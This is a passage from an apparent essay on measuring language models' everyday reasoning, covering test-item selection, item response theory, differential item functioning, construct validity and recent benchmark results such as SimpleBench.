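The careful solver is right more often than the one that follows the cue only if *e* is above 10%. At 5% it is right less often, but it wastes far less time because most of its mistakes are minor. Testers can therefore report *a* and *b* separately and let users apply their own *e* and decide how much each kind of mistake matters to them. A delivery driver and a retired person with no car would weigh the results differently.

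### The case for using exceptions

A rare mistake can matter more than all the common ones together. Water puts out most small fires, but throwing it on burning oil can spread the flames across a kitchen. A chatbot's average accuracy on questions about fires is of little use to someone asking about a particular fire.

Exceptions are also the only items that can distinguish someone who follows a cue from someone who works out the answer, because both give the same answer on ordinary items. For the same reason, the experiments on belief bias needed arguments in which logic and belief disagreed. A representative sample contains too few exceptions to study. At five exceptions per hundred trips, a tester would need about 2,000 trips to collect a hundred exceptions.

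Gigerenzer and colleagues call selecting difficult questions "quite reasonable for testing people's limits", and give the example of a wine taster whose friend sometimes brings up an untypical bottle from the cellar. They add that textbook pictures of visual illusions probably produce the most extreme overconfidence, although vision is generally reliable. Vision scientists have learned a great deal from illusions, but they don't use them to estimate how often people misjudge the length of a table.

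*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments with two-choice questions. Confident answers were more likely to be correct on questions most people got right, but more likely to be wrong on questions most people got wrong. A tester who used only such misleading questions might conclude that people should distrust their strongest beliefs, which would be bad advice for ordinary life.

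### Keeping the failures and retiring the rest

Some tests of language models are built from problems that models have failed. *The Unreasonable Benchmark* (Wang, 2026) describes a collection of everyday questions, crowdsourced by a group that includes Aston University to complement very hard tests such as FrontierMath. The group adds questions when people find new kinds of failure and retires questions that models have "resolved". The stated purpose is to identify persistent shortcomings and help developers make models more reliable.

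Choosing problems that mislead models is a sensible way to find faults, since problems the models solve don't reveal any. But the resulting score doesn't measure how good a model is at everyday problems in general.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 questions that model A failed, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 90%, although the two are equally good. Now suppose instead that A gets a random 10% of questions wrong on each run. When the tester runs A again on the same 100 questions, it will score about 90% and seem to have improved, although it hasn't changed. Running each question several times before deciding whether to keep it would prevent this false improvement, but not the unfair comparison with B.

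Choosing problems because models fail them can also leave a test unable to compare models. ZeroBench's main questions were too hard for the models of its day, so its makers had to use easier sub-questions to tell the models apart. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 81 of the 334 sub-questions correctly.

Wang expects the process to converge on a set of "unreasonable" issues, at which point people could be confident that models are capable and resilient. But the collection could also stop growing because contributors lose interest or run out of ideas, so finding fewer new faults is evidence of a better model only if people keep searching as hard as before.

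Retiring a question also has a drawback, because a later model may fail it again. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes how researchers retire whole benchmarks that they consider saturated. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from about 34% in 2021 to 96.8%, which still left about one wrong answer in thirty. A tester could keep asking a random selection of retired questions to see whether old mistakes return.

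One alternative is to have a program generate the problems at random, as *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) does, with adjustable difficulty. An earlier collection instead contained 30 easy problems that models were known to fail. With random generation, a failure rate of 20% at least means that the model fails about a fifth of the tasks the program generates. But a person still has to write the program, and its settings don't reflect how often each kind of problem comes up in everyday life.

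### The world people live in or the text a model learned from

A language model learns cues from text, not from living somewhere as a person does. The cue "near, so walk" may predict what people write about short trips even better than it predicts how they travel.

For some purposes, problems invented by a language model seem fairly similar to real ones. Jagadish and colleagues asked Claude 2, a model from 2023, to invent thousands of small classification problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. They compared these with 28 real data sets. A simple statistical method levelled off at about 75% accuracy on both, but reached almost 100% on artificial problems of the kind researchers usually write.

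Claude's problems only partly resembled real ones. In real problems, a few features often matter much more than the rest, and the researchers measured this on a scale where a higher score means fewer useful features. Real problems averaged 0.45, Claude's 0.38 and artificial ones 0.32, so Claude's were only about halfway from artificial to real.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method to learning numerical relationships and making decisions. They trained small neural networks on the invented problems and compared them with people in 15 experiments. The networks made many of the same errors as people and predicted individual choices better than several established psychological models. For example, about 75% of the numerical relationships the language model invented were straight lines,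 and both people and the trained networks learn rising straight lines most easily.

These results suggest that a language model's ecological priors, its picture of ordinary life, are good enough to be useful. A tester might therefore ask a model to write a representative sample of everyday problems. Trusting that sample for hidden constraints would be a mistake, because the researchers checked numerical patterns in recorded data, and writers leave out requirements such as the car having to be at the car wash.

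Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a mathematical account of what text can leave out. A task ecology is the mix of tasks that a system faces, including how often each one comes up. For a model in training, the tasks are predicting the next word in many contexts. Let *W* be the true situation, *X* the model's internal code for it, *C* the text so far and *Y* the next word. The lowest prediction error the model can reach is

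$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, X)$$

The *H* term is the uncertainty about the next word that would remain even if the model knew the true situation. The *I* term is the extra error from giving different situations the same code. It is zero when the situations that share a code lead to the same next words throughout the training text.

Some front doors stay open, and others swing shut on whoever is coming through. If no training text ever depended on the difference, a model could treat the two kinds as identical and still predict that text as well as possible. A man with a shopping bag in each hand would notice the difference immediately. A model can therefore fit its training text perfectly and still fail in a world that requires finer distinctions.

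Further training can teach a model a distinction it lacked. Dalla Riva trained tiny models on computer code and measured how much better they predicted code with properly matched brackets than scrambled code. With all brackets removed from the training code, the difference was about zero (−0.002). It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. Dalla Riva doesn't claim to be modelling the largest systems, and brackets are much easier to put into training data than the behaviour of doors.

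The theory doesn't excuse the car wash failures, because the training text had supplied the distinction that the models failed to use. People do write about driving to the car wash, and Wu, Xue and colleagues found that models usually knew the facts they had ignored in similar problems when asked about them separately.

The text a model learned from can help explain its mistakes, but someone deciding whether to follow its advice needs to know how well it does on the problems people bring to it. Those problems aren't a fair sample of life either, since few people ask a chatbot how to get to a café across the road.

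Brunswik's method would still give a useful starting point. Researchers could message volunteers at random moments, ask what practical decision they had just made, and put the same decision to a model. Most of the answers would be dull, but researchers could use them to estimate *e*, the share of everyday decisions in which the obvious answer is wrong. They can't estimate *e* from a collection of failures.

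## How are everyday problems turned into a sound measuring instrument?

Researchers could collect everyday problems by messaging volunteers about their decisions, but they would still have to turn those problems into a test. A model's answer to one question about a locked door depends on the wording, the names and luck as well as on reasoning. Psychologists who write ability tests for people have dealt with this difficulty for decades by writing many versions of a question, predicting which should be harder, and checking the predictions against people's answers.

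### One template, many questions

An item model is a template for generating many versions of a test question. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms. Radicals are features that change how hard a question is, and incidentals are features that shouldn't. Isomorphs are versions with the same radicals but different incidentals, so a tester can swap one for another.

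*Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which people learn a list of numbers. The length of the numbers is a radical, because 135 is harder to remember than 46. The choice of numbers is an incidental, as long as the tester leaves out easy ones such as 222.

A template for the locked-door problem could read: "[Name] is outside her locked front door with [load]. The key is in her [pocket]. [Detail.] Should she first reach for the key, or put down or shift something she is carrying?"

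| Version | Load | Pocket | Detail | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full shopping bag in each hand | Back pocket | None | Starting point |
| 2 | A full watering can in each hand | Coat pocket | None | Isomorph of version 1 |
| 3 | A full shopping bag in each hand | Back pocket | She painted the door green last spring | Changes a radical, the amount of distraction |

The answer is the same each time because she always has to free a hand. Version 2 should be as hard as version 1, and version 3 slightly harder.

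Version 2 may not be a true isomorph, though. People can hook two shopping bags over one wrist, but they would spill two full watering cans that way, so the need to put one down may be more obvious with the cans. Testers have to use data to check whether versions are equally hard. Jahn and colleagues describe a test in which people memorise 20 pairs of shapes. Two versions meant to be equally hard differed by 0.74 pairs at the easiest level and 1.11 at the middle one. People remembered about ten pairs on average, so the differences were small but not negligible.

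Isomorphs also protect less against practice than they seem to. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews studies of people who took an ability test twice. Scores rose by about 0.4 standard deviations when the second test was identical and by about 0.2 when it was an alternative form. But if the alternative form differed only on the surface, the gain was often almost as large as on an identical test. The gains didn't extend to broader abilities, much as models trained on near-copies of test items generalize only shallowly.

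A model that has practised on the shopping-bag problem may therefore do well on the watering-can problem, which could still be a semantic duplicate of something in its training data. Sommer and Arendasy recommend also writing questions that are equally hard for different reasons. A tester could pair the door problem with one about getting a mattress up a narrow staircase, after checking with data that people find both equally hard.

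### Stories with a control condition

In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues tested everyday reasoning about objects and people with 24 story templates, which experts wrote without help from language models. In one story, somebody either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, and the solver picks what happens next from four options. The gentle version is a control. It requires the same reading and offers the same options, but the solver doesn't have to infer that a fall would break the glass.

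Some stories add a second inference. If the ornament was valuable, for instance, its owner will be upset. Each template produces two questions with one inference, four that combine two inferences, and six that check prerequisites. Each of these twelve comes with four levels of help or distraction and five sets of names and objects:

$$24 \times 12 \times 4 \times 5 = 5{,}760$$

That total overstates how much evidence the test provides. A solver who misunderstands the ornament story will probably miss many of its 240 versions, so the results depend heavily on 24 situations.

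Of the 147 people who took part, 53 answered single-inference stories and 94 answered two-inference ones. As expected, people did about five points better on the single-inference stories when the text gave an explicit hint, such as that an ornament was very fragile, and about two points worse when it included something irrelevant, such as a thought about buying a saucepan.

The models tested are now old, but one result shows why the control condition is useful. The table gives estimated accuracy on the two-inference stories, without hints or distractions.

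| What the question requires | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Neither inference (control) | 70% | 82% |
| The first inference | 61% | 60% |
| The second inference | 64% | 61% |
| Both inferences | 52% | 55% |

GPT-4o's average over the four rows is about three points higher than people's. Nearly all of that lead comes from the control questions, which didn't require the inferences being tested.

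The prerequisite questions check whether a solver understands the story, has the necessary knowledge (such as which objects are fragile) and can recognise a question that the story doesn't answer. GPT-4o got 96% of the comprehension questions right but only 59% of the knowledge questions. Yet it correctly answered about 80% of the main questions on the simpler stories, even though those questions were supposed to depend on that knowledge. Either it reached those answers some other way or the knowledge questions were faulty. Human scores might have shown which, but the researchers didn't give people the prerequisite questions because they assumed adults would find them too easy.

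### Varying the statement as well as the story

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, made items from two contexts and two statements. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali. If he turns left (C₁), the piano is on his right (T₁). If he turns right (C₂), it is on his left (T₂). A model that understands turning should satisfy both of these:

$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2), \qquad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

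Each comparison has the same statement on both sides, so a model can't do better by favoring statements that are more common in text. Otherwise, a model could favor "the fox chased the rabbit" over the reverse just because people write it more often.

The EWoK templates also reduce the risk that changing a detail will make the recorded answer wrong. For example, replacing the shopping bags with a rucksack would leave both hands free, which changes the problem. Ivanova and colleagues labelled more than 500 words and phrases by what they can do in a story. If a template needs something that can bounce, the program can choose a ball or a tyre but not a desk. A template for the door problem would need a label for loads that occupy a hand.

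They generated 4,374 items in 11 areas of everyday knowledge and collected 12,480 human judgments. All 20 open models did worse than people overall. The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations. Their accuracy was strongly correlated with the length of an item and how common its words were, while people's accuracy was correlated with these features only weakly or not at all. Length and word frequency were therefore close to incidentals (features that don't affect difficulty) for people, but seem to have acted as radicals (features that do) for the models.

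### When harmless changes aren't harmless

A family puzzle gives the clearest example of this problem. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the solver must work out how many sisters her brother has. If the children all share the same parents, the answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below.

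GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. The researchers ran each version 60 times, so chance can't explain this. A model with a true success rate of 50% would typically miss that figure by about six points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

The models also had the basic skills. Given the same opening, they could reliably say how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are. The number of girls is *M* + 1, the same as the number of sisters Alice's brother has, but models often left Alice out when counting her brother's sisters.

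GPT-4's scores on the separate versions show that its success depended on details that shouldn't matter. Its average over all versions, 48%, hides this and might suggest that the model solves this kind of problem about half the time. Testers who use templates should therefore report the results for each version, or at least the best and the worst.

Steady scores across versions don't prove that a model is reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle, and it did well on all four versions. It could also solve the puzzle when Bob replaced Alice, but it did badly on a similar, unpublished puzzle with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the published puzzle had entered its training data. They trained a small Llama model on the puzzle and got the same pattern, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm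 it for Claude.

Models that reason before answering did better but still varied. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends. OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less. These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that they used too few kinds of problem. The method is still useful for newer models if testers use several templates and keep some private.

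### Ability and difficulty on one scale

An average score treats all questions alike, though some are harder and some reveal more about the solver. Item response theory is a statistical model that links the chance of a correct answer to the solver's ability and the question's properties. The two-parameter version is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here θ is the solver's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. For a question with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a solver with θ = 0 has an even chance:

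$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(0)} = 0.50$$

A solver with θ = 1 does much better:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-1.5)} \approx 0.82$$

Many everyday questions offer two choices, such as walking or driving, so a solver with no idea of the answer can still guess. The three-parameter version adds a floor *c* for this:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = c + (1 - c)P$$

| Ability θ | No guessing | Two choices, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
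| −1 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Guessing makes each answer less informative. Peh and colleagues show that a guessing floor of *c* multiplies the information from a question by 1 − *c*/*P*<sub>guess</sub>. At θ = 0, this factor is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third, so a tester needs about three two-choice questions to learn as much as from one question that can't be answered by guessing.

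Everyday problems fit this model awkwardly in three ways. The first is that they are designed to be easy for people. On a question with difficulty *b* = −3 and discrimination *a* = 1.5, a person of average ability succeeds 98.9% of the time and a person one unit above average 99.8%. Because almost everyone gets such a question right, even hundreds of people's answers might not give a good estimate of its difficulty.

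When a problem has a hidden constraint, a solver who follows the obvious cue does worse than one who guesses. In the car wash test, 33 of 53 models never chose "drive" in ten tries, so a floor of 0.5 would be wrong.

The theory also assumes that, once ability is taken into account, getting one question right doesn't make getting another right any more or less likely. Versions from one template usually break this assumption. Peh and colleagues describe the standard remedy of treating questions that share a situation as a single unit. Fifty versions of the door problem would then count as one large question.

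### Equal scores, different difficulties

Suppose a group of people and a group of models have the same overall score on an everyday test, but 80% of the people and only 40% of the models solve the door problem. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, as measured by the rest of the test. Test makers check for it to find unfair questions, such as a maths problem that requires unusually good English.

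The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts solvers into bands by overall score and compares the groups within each band. In band *k*, let *R* and *W* be the numbers of right and wrong answers from people, *r* and *w* the same for models, and *n* the total. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k R_k w_k / n_k}{\sum_k W_k r_k / n_k}$$

An α of 1 means no difference. If people in a single band give 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and models give 8 right and 12 wrong, α is (80 × 12)/(20 × 8) = 6. People's odds of success are then six times those of models with the same overall score.

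In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel compared students with six chatbots. On a chemistry test taken by 931 students, the two groups had similar overall success rates but did poorly on different questions. On an oxidation question that could be solved by applying fixed rules, 80% of the chatbots' answers were right, against 37% of the students'. In another question, the volumes of two gases "were measured under the same conditions", which implies but doesn't state that the volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas. On that question, 78% of the students' answers were right, against 37% of the chatbots'.

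The second result looks like a failure to notice an unstated requirement, but the question also relied on a long calculation from the previous question, so the chatbots may have carried over an error.

As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. No question should then have favoured either group, but the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged many at least once. A method based on logistic regression gave far fewer false alarms. In the published lists, every question that both methods flagged appears as favouring chatbots under one method and students under the other. This looks like a labelling error, and the raw scores agree with the logistic regression.

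Differential item functioning could also test the claim that rarity in text makes everyday problems hard for models. Researchers would estimate each question's difficulty separately for people and models, put the two sets of estimates on a common scale, and take the difference:

$$d_i = b_i^{\text{models}} - b_i^{\text{people}}$$

They would then search a public training set such as Olmo 3's to rate how rare each problem is. If rarity matters, *d* should be larger for rarer problems. Models may still find some of the problems hard if *d* is unrelated to rarity, but reporting bias would then be a poor explanation for the difficulty.

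The test would have to mix common and rare problems. If every problem were rare, the effect of rarity would lower the models' overall score and no single question would stand out. The common problems should also be similar to the rare ones in other respects, just as carrying coffee on crutches is similar to unlocking a door with full hands.

Translated tests offer some indirect evidence. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult the same questions are for models in English and in other languages. On a set of school maths problems, 48.3% of questions on average differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, after correction for overall shifts. The rate was highest in Swahili and Telugu, at 63%. Much less text exists in these languages than in English, so the result fits the claim about rarity, but poor translation of particular questions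 could produce the same pattern.

### Does the score measure everyday reasoning?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A test can lack it even when the individual questions work well. Peh and colleagues describe two common threats to it. A test may leave out part of the ability, as a test of everyday problems would if it covered only travel, or its scores may depend on something else, such as skill at spotting trick questions.

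Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same ability. If two teams independently write everyday tests in different formats, their tests should rank models similarly. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different abilities. If an everyday test ranked models exactly as a trivia quiz did, there would be little reason to think it measured anything besides general knowledge.

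Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of evidence in 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks for an ability such as reasoning or knowledge often agreed as closely with benchmarks for other abilities as with each other. Some benchmarks agreed more because of a shared format, such as multiple choice, than because of a shared subject. One well-known benchmark for social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

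This is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark measures what it is named for, but it doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same in models. Children's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models with more training may get better at everything. A tester could compare models of similar general strength, or change one ability by training and see whether the score on the everyday test changes too.

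Radicals provide evidence of what a test measures without relying on correlations between tests. *Development and Validation of the Computerised Adaptive Beat Alignment Test (CA-BAT)* describes a test in which people judge whether beeps fall on the beat of a piece of music. The theory behind the test predicts that the task gets harder as the misplaced beeps get closer to the beat. Results that fit this prediction support the claim that the test measures beat perception. For the door problem, a tester could make the need for a free hand less and less explicit. If the test measures how well solvers notice unstated requirements, accuracy should fall at each step. If accuracy depended on the length of the text, the test would probably be measuring something else.

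### Rating what a problem demands

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of many solvers. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate the question itself. They wrote descriptions of 18 kinds of demand a question can make, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and everyday knowledge, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average).

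The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's accuracy at each level of that scale, and its ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, between the levels for undergraduate and graduate knowledge. Adding hundreds of hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but should barely change its ability score.

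One of the scales, atypicality, rates how unlikely a question or something similar is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | What is 2 + 2? |
| 1 | What is the derivative of sin(x)? |
| 2 | Adding two ordinary five-digit numbers |
| 3 | Adding two numbers of 16 and 17 digits |
| 4 | Inventing a system of measurement that shows accuracy by shapes |
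| 5+ | Designing 20 Formula 1 circuits shaped like constellations |

This would help compare everyday problems, but the rating is a language model's estimate, not a count. A rater that had never seen the door problem might give it a 4, while one that had picked up advice about opening doors with a tray might give it a 2.

A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong. It is 50% for a two-choice question, 75% for a four-choice one and 100% for a good open question. Zhou and colleagues' definition also covers solvers who follow obvious cues, but they instruct the rater only to count the options. The car wash question would get 50%, although a solver who followed the obvious cue would always be wrong.

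The scale for everyday knowledge doesn't measure what makes these problems hard either. Knowing what basic kitchen tools are for is level 2, and knowing gift-giving customs in many cultures is level 5 or more. Unlocking a door with your hands full requires very little of this knowledge. Its difficulty would have to be measured on other scales, such as physical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

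### Are models a population?

Most of these statistics come from tests of people, whom researchers can sample from a known population, such as the adults of one country. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that a population of language models is hard even to define. Companies release related versions of the same model, copy one another's methods and withdraw old models within a year or two. A problem's difficulty, estimated from this year's models, may not hold for next year's.

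*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adds that a test calibrated on people may not measure the same ability in a model, even if the model's score looks sensible. People develop the ability to carry shopping and the ability to reason about carrying it together, but a model has only the text, so its high score may come from a different mix of abilities than a person's and predict different things about its behaviour.

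Models are also too similar to one another to replace people when testers estimate how hard questions are. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when 37 models acted as survey respondents, their answers varied less than people's and were similar across models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that too little variation among simulated test-takers makes difficulty estimates unreliable, especially for easy questions that nearly all of them get right. Everyday problems are meant to be easy enough that nearly all people get them right.

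One response is to collect more data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a public collection of 10.7 million answers from 444 models, which lets researchers check whether the statistical assumptions hold. This helps, but the models are not independent samples if many belong to the same few families. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when calculating their margins of error.

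Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from its own answers alone, so adding or removing other models can't change the result. But their 18 scales depend on human and machine judgments of what a question demands, and a problem that people rate as undemanding may be hard for a model for reasons that none of the scales covers.

Testers can also compare a model's results across versions of the same problem, which doesn't require a population of other models. People who see the shopping bags and then the watering cans may notice the pattern, so each person should usually get only one version. A model can answer every version hundreds of times in separate sessions, with nothing carried over between sessions. If it is right 95% of the time with the bags and 40% with the watering cans, something about the load is affecting its answers.

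## How well do current models do, and can a written test reach practical skill?

Models have improved quickly on written tests of everyday reasoning. On SimpleBench, a test about ordinary situations, the best score has doubled since 2024 and is now about the same as people's. The questions cover space and time, social situations, and wording meant to trip up the reader. The test has 213 questions with six answer options each, according to *SimpleBench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each model answers the whole set five times, and its score is the average.

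| Solver | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% |
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025, and a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026. The scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the September leaderboard that the browser company Tabbit marks as unverified. The introduction on the project's own page lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, so it doesn't confirm the two later scores.

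### Nine people and 225 answers

The human score is a weak basis for saying who is ahead. According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes 225 answers in all. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.837 \times 0.163}{225}} \approx 0.025$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 5 percentage points either way. But the answers aren't independent, because a careful person tends to get many questions right and a careless one tends to get many wrong. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

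$$1 + (25 - 1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person. Even a small correlation of 0.05 would make this factor 2.2 and widen the margin to about 7 points.

In June, people led the best model by 1.8 points, and in September the best model led people by 2.9. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so the human score can't show that people were ahead in June or that models had overtaken them by September.

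A second weakness is that the 225 answers were spread over 213 questions, or about one answer per question. With so few answers to compare, nobody can tell whether a question someone got wrong was hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked. The participants were also all native English speakers with at least high-school maths, so they don't represent people in general.

A better baseline would not be very expensive. If 200 people answered 25 questions each, every question would get about 23 answers, and the margin of error would shrink to about 1.5 points, even with the same correlation. The uncertainty in the current baseline doesn't affect the improvement from o1-preview to Fable 5.1, which is far too large to be due to sampling error.

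### Three explanations for the rise

One possible explanation is the wording of the instructions, which include the line "you always pick the most realistic answer". This is a useful hint on a test full of tricks. For example, a question might describe somebody adding snowballs to a bowl in a warm kitchen and ask how many are left after an hour. The word "realistic" could prompt a model to consider melting before it adds up the numbers.

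However, the version of the instructions that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's o-series models contains the same hint. If o1-preview had it too, the hint can't explain the rise unless newer models make better use of it. The hint is more of a problem for predicting how models behave in ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot for advice don't usually tell it to be realistic. Testing the same model with and without the hint would show how much it helps.

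Training on similar questions could also have raised the scores, since the project has published some of its questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that shallow generalization raised Olmo 3's score on unseen murder mysteries by about 21 points, slightly more than the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on SimpleBench. Such training could account for much of the rise, but this comparison isn't evidence that any developer trained a model that way.

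Public questions don't automatically become easy. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a question from GSM8K, a 2021 set of school maths problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. The question is somewhat tricky by accident, and people get it wrong too.

The remaining explanation is that models have become better at reasoning. The best evidence for this would come from new questions that developers have not seen.

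### Newer models on new questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions meant to be easy for people. The Google researchers wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and keep about 80% of them private. Sixteen of the models came out after the questions were finished.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. More than half the families use pictures. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

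The researchers report ordinary accuracy and a much stricter measure of reliability. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

For five right answers, this figure is 5/15, or one third. A family's reliability score is the product of the figures for its four questions, so one mistake in the family's 24 answers cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

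| Model | Accuracy | Reliability, all families | Reliability, reasoning and language | Reliability, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 81.5% | 30.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few questions. If it had been equally likely to get any question wrong, its 97.8% accuracy would have given it a reliability of about 70% (0.978 to the sixteenth power), but it achieved 92.4%. It gets roughly eleven of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and is very consistent on the rest.

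Other models make more scattered mistakes. Among the top twelve, failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, which suggests that most failures did not come from lacking the skill altogether. Sometimes many models failed the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely got the other three questions wrong. Something about that variant must have made it harder, even though the researchers had checked that it was clear and required the same reasoning.

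Four people answered each original question, without calculators or web search, and got 90.8% right. This figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved, which guaranteed a score of at least 75%. They had also chosen the questions because older models had failed them. Both choices favoured people in the comparison, but the best models were still more accurate.

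The stricter measure has no human score, because nobody answered the same question repeatedly or tried a whole family. The nearest equivalent is the share of original questions that all four people solved, which was 63% (86 of 136). GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.5% chance of getting a single question right four times in a row. The comparison is unfair to people, because four different people vary more than one model does, but it shows that 90.8% accuracy is far from perfect reliability.

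### What the new questions say about reasoning

The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from comparing the same model with more and less reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability on mathematical and rule-following tasks was 97.5% when it reasoned at length and 55.1% when it reasoned less. Its training was the same in both conditions, so training on similar questions can't explain the difference. But longer reasoning may still help a model recall a useful method. Many of these tasks also involve rearranging letters or sorting lists, which people seldom do in daily life.

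The evidence about everyday reasoning is thinner because the reasoning and language group has only 18 families. They include questions about physical common sense, cause and effect, and what people mean by what they say. Fable 5.2's reliability on them was 83.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.7% to 100%, so the small differences between the models in the table mean very little. Fable 5.2's large improvement over Fable 5.1 came mostly from questions about pictures and positions.

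Eight percent of the wrong answers look like retrieval, because the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed the condition that made that solution right. Another language model classified the errors, so the figure is approximate.

These errors make up less than 1% of the answers in the study, but most questions gave models no opportunity to make them, so the rate on altered riddles alone must be higher. People made similar mistakes. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

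Better reasoning therefore likely accounts for some of the rise in scores on everyday tests, though nobody has measured how much. Researchers could investigate this by writing two sets of new questions that require the same everyday knowledge, one in the style of SimpleBench and one that looks very different. If newer models had improved equally on both sets, practice with SimpleBench-style questions would be a poor explanation for the higher scores.

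Epoch AI suspects that the remaining slips matter little in practice, because a model that makes one during a larger task will often catch it later. This is plausible, but a short written question can't test it, because the test ends once the model gives its first answer.

### What a description gives away

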